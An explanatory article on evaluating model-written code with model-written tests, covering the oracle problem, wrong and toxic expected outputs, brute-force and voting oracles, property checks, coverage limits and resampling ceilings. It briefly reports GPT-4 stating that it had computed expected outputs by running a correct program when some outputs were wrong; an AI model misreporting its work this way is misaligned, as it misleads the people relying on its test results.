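# Judging generated code with tests written by a model

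## What a test is and how it judges a program

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the output a correct program should give. Programmers have long written tests by hand. Language models, which turn a request in plain words into text or code, now write them too, and often the same model writes both a program and the tests used to decide whether to keep it. Many of the problems this can cause come from how tests work, and testers knew about them long before language models existed.

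### One task, two programs, four tests

For the task "return the sum of two numbers", one program correctly returns `a + b`, while another returns `a * b`, perhaps because its writer misread the task. A test for either program consists of an input, such as 2 and 3, and an expected output, 5. In the programming language Python, this test can be written as `assert add(2, 3) == 5`, which calls the function with 2 and 3 and compares the result with 5. *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an early study of tests written by a model, uses the standard rule that a program passes if it runs without errors and its output matches the expected output. The first program passes because it returns 5, and the second fails because it returns 6.

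The test itself can also be at fault. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests into four classes by running each one on a correct and a faulty version of the same code. The little task has an example of every class:

| Test | `a + b` (correct) | `a * b` (wrong) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 give 5 | passes | fails | fault-revealing |
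| 2 and 2 give 4 | passes | passes | weak |
| 2 and 3 give 6 | fails | passes | fault-enforcing |
| 2 and 3 give 7 | fails | fails | invalid |

The test with 2 and 2 is correct but too easy, since adding and multiplying both give 4. The test with 6 does more harm because it rejects the correct program and accepts the wrong one.

Sorting tests this way requires knowing which program is correct. Without that knowledge, only the passes and fails are available. Here each program passes two of the four tests, so counting passes gives a tie.

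A program that always returns 5 would pass even the good test in the first row. More tests would catch that program, but they can cover only a finite number of inputs, so passing them all is evidence that a program is correct rather than proof.

### How researchers decide that a program is correct

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a way of marking the answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark used very often in this field, together with OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems. Each describes a Python function in words and comes with an average of 7.7 tests.

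A *candidate program* is one of several programs a model writes for the same task. A *reference solution* is a program that people assume is correct and use to check tests or other programs. The *hidden tests* are the benchmark's own tests. Researchers keep them from the model and from any method that chooses among the candidates, and run them only at the end to decide whether the submitted program is correct. A *generated test* is one that a model wrote.

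Comparing a candidate's text with the reference solution is an unreliable way to judge it, because equivalent programs can be written differently. For example, `a + b` and `b + a` compute the same sum, and longer tasks have an enormous number of equivalent programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues checked BLEU, a common measure of textual overlap, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than programs that behaved exactly like the reference.

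The usual score on a benchmark is *pass@1*, the share of tasks solved when one program is submitted per task. Its relative *pass@k* counts a task as solved if any of k programs passes the hidden tests. To estimate it, researchers draw n programs for a task, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k picks are wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a task and 5 are correct. Pass@1 for that task is 5%, pass@10 is about 42%, and pass@100 is 100%. The programs are the same in all three cases, and only the number of tries has changed.

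Tests can misjudge a program in two ways. A *false accept* is a wrong program that passes the tests. This happens when the tests are too easy, or when an expected output is wrong in the same way as the program. A *false reject* is a correct program that fails the tests, most simply because an expected output is wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the older literature by Barr, Harman and colleagues, makes the same distinction by comparing verdicts with a "ground truth" that is always right. A way of judging is *sound* if it accepts only correct programs, and so makes no false accepts, and *complete* if it accepts every correct program, and so makes no false rejects. The survey adds that, in general, no practical method is both.

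Hidden tests can also reject reasonable programs. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), a study of tasks that models consistently fail, traces many failures on the hard part of the BigCodeBench benchmark to vague task descriptions paired with overly specific tests. In one case, models had to produce a table, made a reasonable guess at the column names, and failed because the tests required other names. When researchers call a program correct, they nearly always mean that it passed the hidden tests, which is not always the same as being correct.

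### Recording what code does and stating what it should do

A tester can get an expected output in two ways. One is to run the existing program and record the result. This makes a *regression test*, which is meant to detect whether a later change alters the program's behavior. The other is to work out the output from the task description, which makes a *specification test*.

This difference determines what a test can find. Suppose the faulty `a * b` is already in use and somebody builds a regression test from it. The program returns 6 for 2 and 3, so the test expects 6 and the faulty program passes. The test will then fail when somebody repairs the program. A regression test can show that new code differs from old code, which is useful when the old code was right, but only a specification test can show that code was wrong from the start. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Nexus* that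 most automatic test generators have relied on regression outputs because they take no extra work to obtain.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often regression tests written by a model enforce a fault in the code. They planted small faults, which the projects' own tests missed, in each of 145 pull requests (changes that developers submit to a shared codebase) from three open-source projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They then had a model write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests enforced the fault, and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others passed on both the faulty and the original code or failed on both.

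The faults were artificial, and the lopsided result is partly due to the procedure. The model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the code it was given, so a test that exposed the fault survived only if the model ran out of turns. But the procedure copies existing tools, which also discard tests that still fail. Such tools assume that the code is correct and that any disagreement is a mistake in the test.

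Specification tests suit test-driven development, in which programmers turn the requirements into tests before anyone writes the program. They are also needed to judge a program that a model has just produced, since no trusted earlier version exists to copy outputs from. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) defines the setting by the requirement that the task description justify the expected output, regardless of what programs are available.

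### The oracle problem

In software testing, an *oracle* is any means of deciding whether an output is right or wrong. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of knowing the right output for a given input. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to William Howden's work in 1978, and they write that the field had advanced much further in generating inputs automatically than in checking the outputs. When no formal specification or other automatic check is adequate, they write, the last resort is a person who knows what the program is for.

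Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Filling in a hard sudoku may take an hour, while checking a finished one takes a minute. Tests make part of judging a program easy, since running it takes little effort and the comparison with the expected output is exact. But the expected output has to come from somewhere other than the program being tested. Anyone can supply it for the sum of 2 and 3. If the task is to find the shortest route through thirty towns, writing down the right length for a particular thirty towns requires finding the shortest route through them.

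Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) state the circularity formally in *DuET*. They define output prediction as a function that takes a task description and an input and returns an output. If a correct program is available, the function reduces to running that program, but then nobody would need the test. One workaround is to have a model write a program anyway and use its outputs as the expected ones. Han and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. The outputs were all correct on problems where the generated program was right on every test input, but those are the problems where a test is least needed. On problems where the program failed at least one input, only 39.4% of the outputs were correct.

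Several sources suggest that the expected output is the weakest part of a model-written test. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write complete tests for seven benchmarks and then checked the wrong ones by hand. On every benchmark, roughly 80% or more of the errors were in the expected output. On HumanEval, 89% were in the expected output and 11% were inputs that were invalid or made no sense. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also lists the correctness of expected outputs as a central open challenge, because a test's expected output can match what a faulty program produces.

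A model is more likely to give the right expected output for a test if it chooses an easy input, such as three towns instead of thirty for a route-finding program. But easy inputs may expose fewer mistakes. Liang and colleagues looked at this with a 9-billion-parameter model that they had trained partly to find revealing inputs. About 41% of the tests they asked it for were fully correct. Of the 27 inputs that could each have exposed more than half of the known wrong programs for a task, it gave the right output for 3. The exact rate means little, because the model and the counts are small, and a version trained without any reward for revealing inputs got 10 of its 25 right. An easy input can also be revealing, as 2 and 3 are enough to distinguish adding from multiplying. Still, a model that produces more correct tests may only be choosing easier inputs.

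Another way to test a program without knowing the right answer is to check less than the whole output. A program that crashes is wrong whatever the answer should have been. A sorting program's output has to be in order and contain the same items as the input, and a tester can verify both without sorting anything. Barr and colleagues call such checks partial oracles. For the sum, one could check that swapping the two numbers leaves the result unchanged, but the faulty `a * b` also passes that check. Checking that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged would catch the fault. Partial checks can take little work and still be useful, but somebody has to think of the right one.

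Finding an input that exposes a bug can also be hard. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received subtly wrong programs and had to find an input on which each one failed. A hidden correct solution supplied the right outputs, so the models did not face the usual oracle problem. They succeeded on fewer than 9% of the problems. That figure dates from early 2025 and is a poor guide to 2026 models, but it supports the study's narrower claim that finding the flaw in a nearly correct program can be harder for a model than solving the problem.

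### Many programs and no way to pick one

Expected outputs are hard to get right, but models are still used to write tests because a model's first program may well be wrong, while a hundred programs written with some randomness often include at least one that is correct. According to Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the Codex model code-cushman-001 solved 33.5% of HumanEval problems with one program (pass@1) and 77.4% when any of a hundred could count (pass@100). A stronger Codex model, code-davinci-002, went from 47.0% to 92.1%. On competition problems, which are much harder, code-davinci-002 solved 0.7% with one program and 13.9% when any of a thousand could count.

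Those models are now outdated, but the figures show why researchers began this work. Pass@100 is the share of problems that would be solved if someone with the hidden tests picked the best of a hundred programs. A programmer who wants one working function doesn't have those tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tried a method that needs no tests. They picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest probability, averaged over its tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time). For a version of Codex with extra training, this raised the share of solved problems from 37.7% to 44.5%. Picking with the hidden tests gave 77.5%, so using the model's probabilities closed about a sixth of the gap.

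Chen, Zhang and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect users to supply the missing tests for every problem, so they had the model that wrote the programs write the tests too. This spares users the work, but the oracle problem returns, and the model may also misread the task the same way twice. If it took "sum" to mean "product" when it wrote the program, it may write 6 as the expected output for 2 and 3.

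Besides being used to pick a program, such tests can help improve programs and models. A failed test can guide a repair, and test results can be used in *reinforcement learning*. In this form of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score called the *reward*, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a false accept makes the model more likely to write similar programs.

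## Writing the tests: inputs and expected outputs

Writing a test means choosing an input and finding its expected output. A model can do both at once or use a different method for each. *ALGO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a problem from the programming site LeetCode that can illustrate how the methods differ. Several mechanics divide up a number of cars and repair them at the same time. A mechanic of rank r needs r × n² minutes to repair n cars. Given the ranks and the number of cars, a program must return the shortest time in which the mechanics can repair all the cars.

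Suppose the ranks are 4, 2, 3 and 1 and there are ten cars. The best plan gives four cars to the mechanic of rank 1 and two to each of the others, and the work takes 16 minutes. A plausible but wrong program shares the cars evenly and gives the two left over to the fastest mechanics. The mechanic of rank 2 then repairs three cars, which takes 18 minutes. This program fails a test on this input if the expected output is 16, but passes if the expected output is 18.

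### Choosing the input

The simplest method is to ask the model for complete assertions, such as `assert repair_cars([4, 2, 3, 1], 10) == 16`. One request produces both the input and the expected output. But the model has to write out every input in full, which rules out a test with a list of 100,000 mechanics.

Even short tests can go wrong this way. In *Automating Autograding*, Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024) first asked GPT-4 for a list of inputs and expected outputs. It sometimes wrote a few tests and then a comment suggesting that someone add more. Some expected outputs were wrong, even when the researchers told GPT-4 to get them by running a correct program and it replied that it had. Asking for a Python script that produces the tests worked better.

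A script like this is called an *input generator*. A line or two of code can produce 100,000 random ranks, or 100,000 copies of the slowest one. Large inputs expose programs that are correct but too slow. Random inputs tend to miss special cases, so Alkafaween and colleagues had GPT-4 list the unusual cases, write a test for each, and then add 100 random tests.

### Inputs that break the task's rules

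Most tasks restrict their inputs, and the repair task makes sense only if there is at least one mechanic. With ten cars and an empty list of mechanics, no answer is right. Zhang and colleagues print two correct programs, a slow one and a fast one. On the empty list, the slow one would return infinity and the fast one would crash while looking up the highest rank. A test with infinity as its expected output would reject the fast program, even though that program is right on every input the task allows.

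Alkafaween and colleagues had GPT-4 write test suites for 26 C programming exercises from an introductory course at the University of Auckland, then ran the suites on 26,787 student submissions. GPT-4 only had to choose the inputs, because the expected outputs came from the instructor's reference solution. Even so, invalid inputs in two exercises made the suites reject more than 1,200 correct submissions.

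In one exercise, students had to draw a path on a grid from a cell marked 1 to a cell marked 2. GPT-4 wrote a test that put both marks in the same cell, so the 2 overwrote the 1 and the path had no start. That test rejected 363 correct submissions. In the other exercise, students had to replace the letters between two positions in a string. According to its description, the positions would always be valid and in order, but GPT-4 wrote one test with a negative starting position and another with the start after the end. Some of its random tests also ran one position too far. Together, these tests rejected 861 correct submissions.

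A few correct submissions passed anyway because they happened to handle the impossible input the same way as the reference solution. The researchers give the example of a program that prints which of two different numbers is larger. Given 7 and 7, one correct program prints "First", another prints "Second", and a third prints nothing. Which of these programs passes depends on how the instructor wrote the reference solution.

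The suites were otherwise good. They accepted every correct submission in 23 of the 26 exercises, and they let through only 0.2% of the wrong submissions, compared with 14.6% for the instructors' tests.

One safeguard is a *validator*, a short program that checks each input against the task's rules. Zhang and colleagues had the model write one along with the input generator. This takes little work, but if the model leaves out a rule, the validator accepts inputs that break it.

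Another safeguard is to run each input on several programs known to be correct and drop it if they disagree. A single program is not enough. Alkafaween and colleagues discarded any test that crashed the reference solution, but the invalid inputs in the two exercises did not crash it. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, found that adding more correct programs removed more tests, but some of those tests were valid and failed only because a slow program ran out of time. The researchers settled on eight fast, correct programs per task. That suits people building a benchmark, but someone judging a new program usually has no correct programs to run the inputs on.

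### Letting the model predict the output

The cheapest way to get an expected output is to have the model write it next to the input. This route is open for almost any task and needs no extra program. What it lets in is ordinary mistakes. In the repair task, a model that simply shared the cars evenly would write 18 instead of 16. (The slip is invented, and a strong current model would probably get such a small case right. Longer inputs leave more room for error.)

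In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Amazon Q Developer and Llama 3.3 write test suites for the functions in HumanEval. They ran the suites on the benchmark's own solutions and counted 151 errors. In 64.9% of these, the test ran but its assertion failed, which on a correct program usually means that the expected output was wrong. Another 11.3% were indentation errors, all from Amazon Q, which had often left test functions unfinished. Syntax errors and lookups of nonexistent keys each made up 4.6%. The models made about as many errors when they saw the code (78) as when they saw only its description (73).

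These percentages are shares of the errors, so they do not measure how many tests were wrong. The most common error, a false assertion, is also the hardest to notice. Python reports bad indentation immediately, but Alves and colleagues needed correct solutions to recognize the false assertions.

Other studies measured how often the tests themselves are wrong. *DeCon* (2025) reports that 62.4% of the assertions four models wrote for HumanEval were wrong. With newer models and harder tasks, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Meets Verification* that 30% to 65% of tests written in one step failed on the correct solution.

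Taherkhani and colleagues also sorted 100 invalid tests by cause:

| Cause | Tests |
|---|---|
| Expects behavior that the description never asked for | 28 |
| Calls a library or function wrongly | 19 |
| Misunderstands what the function should do | 15 |
| Misreads a special case | 12 |
| The description is ambiguous or incomplete | 12 |
| Input breaks the stated rules | 7 |
| Output has the wrong format | 7 |

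More than half of these tests came from inventing or misreading a requirement. No category is specifically for calculation errors, although the existing categories may include some. This matters for the remaining routes because a program calculates more reliably than a model but won't detect that the model misread the task.

### Computing the output with a slow program

A program that solves a task usually has to be fast as well as correct, but one that only supplies expected outputs can be slow, so it can be much simpler. It can use *brute force*, trying every possibility and keeping the best. Ten cars can be shared among four mechanics in 286 ways, and a brute-force program calculates the time for each and returns the smallest, 16. This is the correct output for the input where the careless prediction gave 18, and the model could write the program without using a clever method.

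Zhang and colleagues built *ALGO* on this difference. They asked ChatGPT for a brute-force program for each task and kept asking until the program gave the right outputs on the examples in the task description. They then checked the results using the sites' own judging systems and an experienced competitive programmer. They also measured how often ChatGPT could write an efficient solution:

| Benchmark | Brute-force program correct | Efficient program correct |
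|---|---|---|
| LeetCode (35 recent problems) | 88.5% | 41.2% |
| CodeContests (165 competition problems) | 72.0% | 7.9% |
| HumanEval | 70.1% | 72.5% |

On the first two benchmarks, the hard part is finding a fast method, which a brute-force program doesn't need. HumanEval descriptions already more or less give the method, so the slow program is no easier to write than the normal one. Brute force therefore helps most with puzzles and competition problems. It can't be used when there is no manageable set of possibilities to try.

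A brute-force program's running time grows quickly with the size of the input. For example, ten mechanics can share a hundred cars in more than 4 trillion ways. Zhang and colleagues limited each input variable to a length of 10 and skipped any input on which the brute-force program ran out of time, so their tests could not catch mistakes that appear only on large inputs. On LeetCode, the verdicts from these tests matched the site's in only 74.3% of cases, although 88.5% of the brute-force programs were correct. Part of the gap may come from programs that passed the small tests but were too slow for the site.

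The other possible error with this method is a misreading of the task, which the brute-force program repeats on every input. Even so, the brute-force tests were more useful than tests ChatGPT wrote directly. When one of 20 programs was submitted for each CodeContests problem, choosing it with ChatGPT's own tests solved 6.8% of problems, compared with 12.0% for the brute-force tests.

### Letting several programs vote

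A model can also write several ordinary programs, run them all on the input, and take the most common output as the expected one. Suppose it writes five programs for the repair task. If three return 16 and two return 18 because they share the cars evenly, the expected output is 16. The programs can use fast methods, so large inputs are less of a problem than with brute force. The drawback is having to write several programs and run each of them on every input.

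Voting works badly when a task has several right answers. If the repair task asked for the plan instead of the time, correct programs could return different plans and split the vote. Voting also removes only the mistakes that few programs make. If three of the five programs wrongly share the cars evenly, the expected output becomes 18. On hard tasks, where most of a model's programs are wrong, voting does little to prevent wrong expected outputs.

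### Checking a property

The last route uses a partial check, or property, in place of an expected output. For example, adding a mechanic can never make the repairs take longer, because the others can still do all the work. One mechanic of rank 1 repairs ten cars in 100 minutes. If a mechanic of rank 100 joins and the cars are shared evenly, the repairs take 2,500 minutes, so the even-sharing program fails the check.

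The repair task has a property that only the correct answer satisfies: the mechanics can finish in that time but not in one minute less. For the original ten cars, 18 fails because they could also finish in 17, and 16 passes because they could repair only eight cars in 15 minutes. Many tasks have only weaker properties, which a wrong answer can also satisfy.

*Property-based testing* automates this kind of check. The writer states a property and describes the kind of input to try. A tool such as Hypothesis (for Python) then generates many random inputs and looks for one that breaks the property. When it finds one, it reduces it to a simpler input that still fails.

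In *PGS*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models generate code and write properties it should satisfy. On 100 competition problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% and wrote accurate checks for 87%. On the hard problems, it solved 32.4% and wrote accurate checks for 76.5%. The researchers then used the few example tests supplied with each task to discard any property that a known right answer violated, which raised the overall accuracy of the checks to 93%.

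Accurate checks can still miss many wrong programs. In another experiment with the same model, 25.3% of programs gave a wrong answer without crashing. When He and colleagues added the properties to the code, about half of these programs triggered a failed check. The other half, 12.6% of all programs, satisfied every property but were still wrong. Writing the properties also takes extra tokens. Each round of the method used about 1.6 times as many as a simple method that relied on ordinary test results.

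Properties can check tests as well as programs. *DeCon* does this with *postconditions*, statements that must hold for a program's output. In its experiments, model-written postconditions identified more than 64% of the wrong assertions.

Choosing inputs remains a problem. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked models to expose them using only the documentation as a guide to correct behavior. When the instructions required property-based tests, the models found between 42.1% of the bugs (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, found 81.2%. The researchers chose bugs that property-based tests could expose, so the figures are weak evidence about bugs in general.

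They also compared failures under these instructions with failures under an open-ended request, which led the models to write ordinary tests with fixed inputs. In a sample of the ordinary tests that failed, 59% had a wrong expected value and 32% used a few hand-picked inputs that missed the bug. The property-based tests mostly failed because of their inputs. In 31% of the sampled cases, the test filtered out the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% the generator's range did not include them. Similarly, in the repair task, if a generator gave all the mechanics the same rank, sharing the cars evenly would always be right, and no property could expose the wrong program.

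### How the routes compare

Luo and colleagues tested three of the routes, and a method that gets expected outputs from a correct program, on 877 competition problems. They counted a test as valid if all eight of their correct programs passed it. They then measured what share of known wrong programs the valid tests exposed. Each cell below gives the share of valid tests, then the share of wrong programs exposed.

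| Source of the expected output | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 33% / 24% | 42% / 29% | 38% / 17% |
| Brute-force program | 32% / 31% | 24% / 24% | 28% / 29% |
| Vote among programs | 65% / 36% | 51% / 27% | 20% / 12% |
| Correct program | 55% / 62% | 69% / 58% | 47% / 59% |

None of the methods that work without a correct program is best for all three models. Voting was the best of them for Claude Sonnet 4 and the worst for DeepSeek-V3. The brute-force tests look much weaker in Luo and colleagues' results than in Zhang and colleagues', but the two measures differ. Zhang and colleagues counted correct brute-force programs, while Luo and colleagues counted valid tests, so their measure treats a correct program run on an invalid input as a failure.

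Tests that took their expected outputs from a correct program exposed at least about twice as many wrong programs as tests from the other sources. Part of that advantage may come from the inputs, because this method also called for separate generators for random and extreme cases. But between 31% and 53% of its tests were also invalid, depending on the model. Because a correct program produced the expected outputs, the errors were probably in the inputs, which either broke the problem's rules or made at least one correct program run out of time.

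### Filtering tests without a reference solution

Every method produces some wrong tests, so another option is to write many and discard the suspicious ones. *ConVerTest*, a method by Taherkhani and colleagues, does this without a reference solution.

The model first writes a scenario for each test, with the input and the function call but no expected output. Predicting the output is a separate step because a model doing both at once may choose easy scenarios whose outputs it can predict. The model then completes each scenario several times. The method groups completions that make the same check, even if they use different variable names, and keeps the most common check. This is like the vote among programs, but it counts predictions instead of programs.

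The model also writes several candidate programs. It drafts each one, generates and answers questions about possible mistakes, and revises the code if it finds a problem. The method then runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass the same tests. It favors groups that are large and pass many tests, and uses one program from the best group in place of the missing reference solution. The method keeps the tests that this program passes and discards the rest.

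The researchers tried the method on BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks use many software libraries, and on LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems written to avoid overlap with older benchmarks. For each stage, the table gives the percentage of tests that the benchmark's correct solution passed.

| Benchmark and model | Written in one step | Scenario, then vote | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 62 | 76 | 91 |
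| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5-mini | 61 | 72 | 86 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma | 35 | 51 | 90 |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 54 | 73 | 88 |
| LBPP, GPT-5-mini | 70 | 77 | 84 |
| LBPP, Gemma | 38 | 53 | 84 |

The filter kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests. Line coverage of the correct program fell by at most two percentage points.

Most of the improvement in validity seems to come from the filter. Filtering alone, without the separate scenarios, the vote or the self-questioning, raised the share of Qwen3-Coder's tests that were valid from 62% to 86% on BigCodeBench-Hard and from 54% to 89% on LBPP. Without the other steps, however, the surviving tests ran fewer lines of the code. For GPT-5-mini on LBPP, the share of lines run fell from 91% to 65%.

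The vote and the filter both rely on agreement, so they offer little protection when a model misreads a task the same way every time. If the stand-in program for the repair task shares the cars evenly, the filter will keep a test that expects 18 and throw away the one that expects 16.

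## Checking whether generated tests are good enough

A filter that removed every wrong test could still leave only tests that are too easy. In the repair task, for example, a valid test could have one mechanic of rank 1 and one car as its input, and one minute as its output. The program that shares the cars evenly passes this test, and almost any other program would too. Judging a *suite*, the set of tests for one task, therefore requires more than one measure.

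### What the measures count

*Test correctness* is the share of tests with an allowed input and the right expected output. Researchers usually count a test as correct if programs they trust pass it. This measure doesn't account for how easy the tests are, so a suite of only one-car tests would score 100%.

Researchers check whether tests expose mistakes by running them on programs known to be wrong. Liang and colleagues compute two rates. The *potential kill rate* is the share of these programs that the chosen inputs would expose if the expected outputs were correct. The *effective kill rate* is the share that tests with correct expected outputs actually expose.

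Suppose a collection has ten wrong programs and a suite has two tests. The first test's input could expose programs a and b, and the second's could expose b and c. The potential kill rate is 30%, because the inputs could expose three of the ten programs. If only the first test has the right expected output, the suite misses c but still exposes a and b, so the effective kill rate is 20%.

When a wrong program fails a test whose expected output is wrong, this does not count as an effective kill. In the repair task with ten cars, the correct answer is 16 minutes. A test that expects 17 rejects the even-sharing program, which returns 18, but it also rejects every correct program.

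The gap between the two rates can be large. Liang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, write five tests for each of 142 competition problems. The test inputs could have exposed 24.1% of the wrong programs, but the correct tests exposed only 12.2%. The share of correct tests is a poor substitute for either rate. Further training raised that share from 28.6% to 42.5%, but raised the effective kill rate only from 12.2% to 14.2%.

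A wrong expected output does more damage if it matches the output of a wrong program. A *toxic test* is one that some wrong program passes and a correct program fails. The test that expects 18 is toxic because the even-sharing program passes it. If someone picks the program that passes the most tests, this test favors the even-sharing program over the correct one, while the test that expects 17 favors neither because both programs fail it. Measured by test correctness, the two tests are equally bad.

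A whole suite has a *false-accept rate* (out of all wrong programs) and a *false-reject rate* (out of all correct ones). Neither means much alone, because a suite that rejects everything has no false accepts. If a program must pass every test, adding a test can only lower the false-accept rate or leave it unchanged, and can only raise the false-reject rate or leave it unchanged. The false rejects add up quickly. If each expected output has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a suite of 20 tests has only a 36% chance of containing no wrong output. (Real mistakes tend to cluster on hard tasks, so more suites would escape than this suggests.)

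### Why coverage is a weak guide

All of these measures require programs known to be correct or wrong. *Coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, requires only the program under test, which helps explain its popularity. But the test "2 and 2 give 4" executes the only line of the program `a * b` without exposing the mistake. A suite can reach 100% line coverage without any meaningful check of the output, as *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) points out. Coverage also can't reveal a special case that the programmer forgot to handle, because there is no line for it.

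A stricter alternative is the *mutation score*. A tool makes many small changes to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and counts how many changed versions the tests reject. This score does depend on the tests' expected outputs, but it uses the existing program as the standard. Suppose that program is mistakenly `a * b`. The faulty test "2 and 3 give 6" rejects the changed versions `a + b` and `a - b`, so it scores well by enforcing the mistake.

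*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examines how well test suites selected for high line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score detect faults in model-written code. Across several models and benchmarks, the suites triggered between 25% and 78% of the faults but detected at most 10%. The tests ran the faulty code without asserting the right behavior.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) reports a similar gap for tests that a model wrote after seeing which lines of a faulty program its earlier tests had not run. These tests detected 18.2% of the faults in HumanEval programs and 23.5% of those in programs for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, but triggered about three times as many. Directing the model to the task description instead produced tests that found 31 HumanEval faults and 28 LiveCodeBench faults that the coverage-guided tests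 missed. The coverage-guided tests found 4 and 5 that the description-guided tests missed. Showing a model the uncovered lines of a wrong program seems to lead it to test for what the program does rather than what the task requires.

Coverage is sometimes informative. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) compared test suites from different models and found a moderate to strong relationship between coverage and bugs detected when the models wrote the tests from bug-free code, but a weak one when they wrote them from buggy code. So coverage is some help in protecting code that already works, but much less in judging a new program that may be wrong.

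Test suites with similar coverage can also differ widely in how well they detect faults. On real bugs from Python projects, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that model-written tests detected faults at four times the rate of human-written ones with nearly the same coverage. This isn't a fair comparison of people and models, because the model had relevant context from the project and the human tests were general-purpose, but coverage still barely reflected the difference.

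*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines which gaps in tests such scores hide. Four models wrote 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. About a fifth of the tests did not run successfully. Wrong assertions caused 15.6% of those failures, and these tests could still add to coverage. The tests that ran successfully nearly always tried both values of a true-or-false input, but they tried empty inputs in only 38.8% of the cases where these applied, missing (null) inputs in 34.8%, and negative numbers in 23.8%. They also rarely checked error-handling code. These gaps were smaller but still present in simple functions.

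### What a pass is worth

A passing program's chance of being correct depends on both the suite's error rates and the proportion of programs that were correct to begin with.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 20% are correct. Correct programs always pass the tests, and a wrong one passes with probability 0.1. All 200 correct programs pass, along with about 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so a passing program is correct with probability 200/280, or about 71%. Now suppose only 2% of the programs are correct. The 20 correct programs pass along with about 98 wrong ones, and the probability falls to about 17%. In general, if a share p of programs is correct and a wrong program passes with probability f,

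P(correct, given a pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The tests are equally good in both cases, but a pass on the hard task is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. For a pass to be 90% reliable when p is 0.02, f would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.002.

False rejects also lower the chance that a passing program is correct. If correct programs pass with probability t, p becomes tp in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. With p at 0.02 and f at 0.1, tests that reject half of the correct programs let through 10 correct programs and 98 wrong ones out of 1,000, so a program that passes has about a 9% chance of being correct. If f were zero, every program that passed would be correct, and the only effect of false rejects would be that more programs had to be written.

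### Why trying again has a ceiling

A common way to use tests is *resampling*, which means generating programs until one passes and then submitting it. More attempts make a pass more likely, but they don't make the pass worth more. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. If s = tp + (1 − p)f is the chance that a program passes, then after at most N attempts

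P(submitting a correct program) = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor tp / s is the worth of a pass, and the rest is the chance of getting one. With p at 0.02, f at 0.1 and no false rejects, the results are:

| Programs generated, at most | At least one of N is correct | Submitted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 100 | 87% | 17% |

A hundred programs very probably include a correct one, but resampling will usually stop at a wrong one first. Its success rate can't exceed 17%, however many more programs it generates.

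By the same formula, filtering a single program can't raise the chance of submitting a correct one, because with N = 1 that chance is tp, which is never more than p. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real projects. With one attempted repair per task, letting a model decide whether to accept it lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct repairs and there was nothing else to submit.

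Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated the ceiling on real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task with each of several models and filtered them with the benchmark's original tests. They used HumanEval+, a version with many more tests, to decide which programs were really correct. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and an incorrect program that converted every number to a whole number passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

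Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because a program from the weaker model that passed the tests was less likely to be correct than an untested program from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues say that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect.

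They also considered what happens if submitting a wrong program does harm. A correct submission earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and submitting nothing earned 0. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. Easy tasks usually produce a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard tasks, where p is small and a pass is weaker evidence that the program is correct. With smaller penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models.

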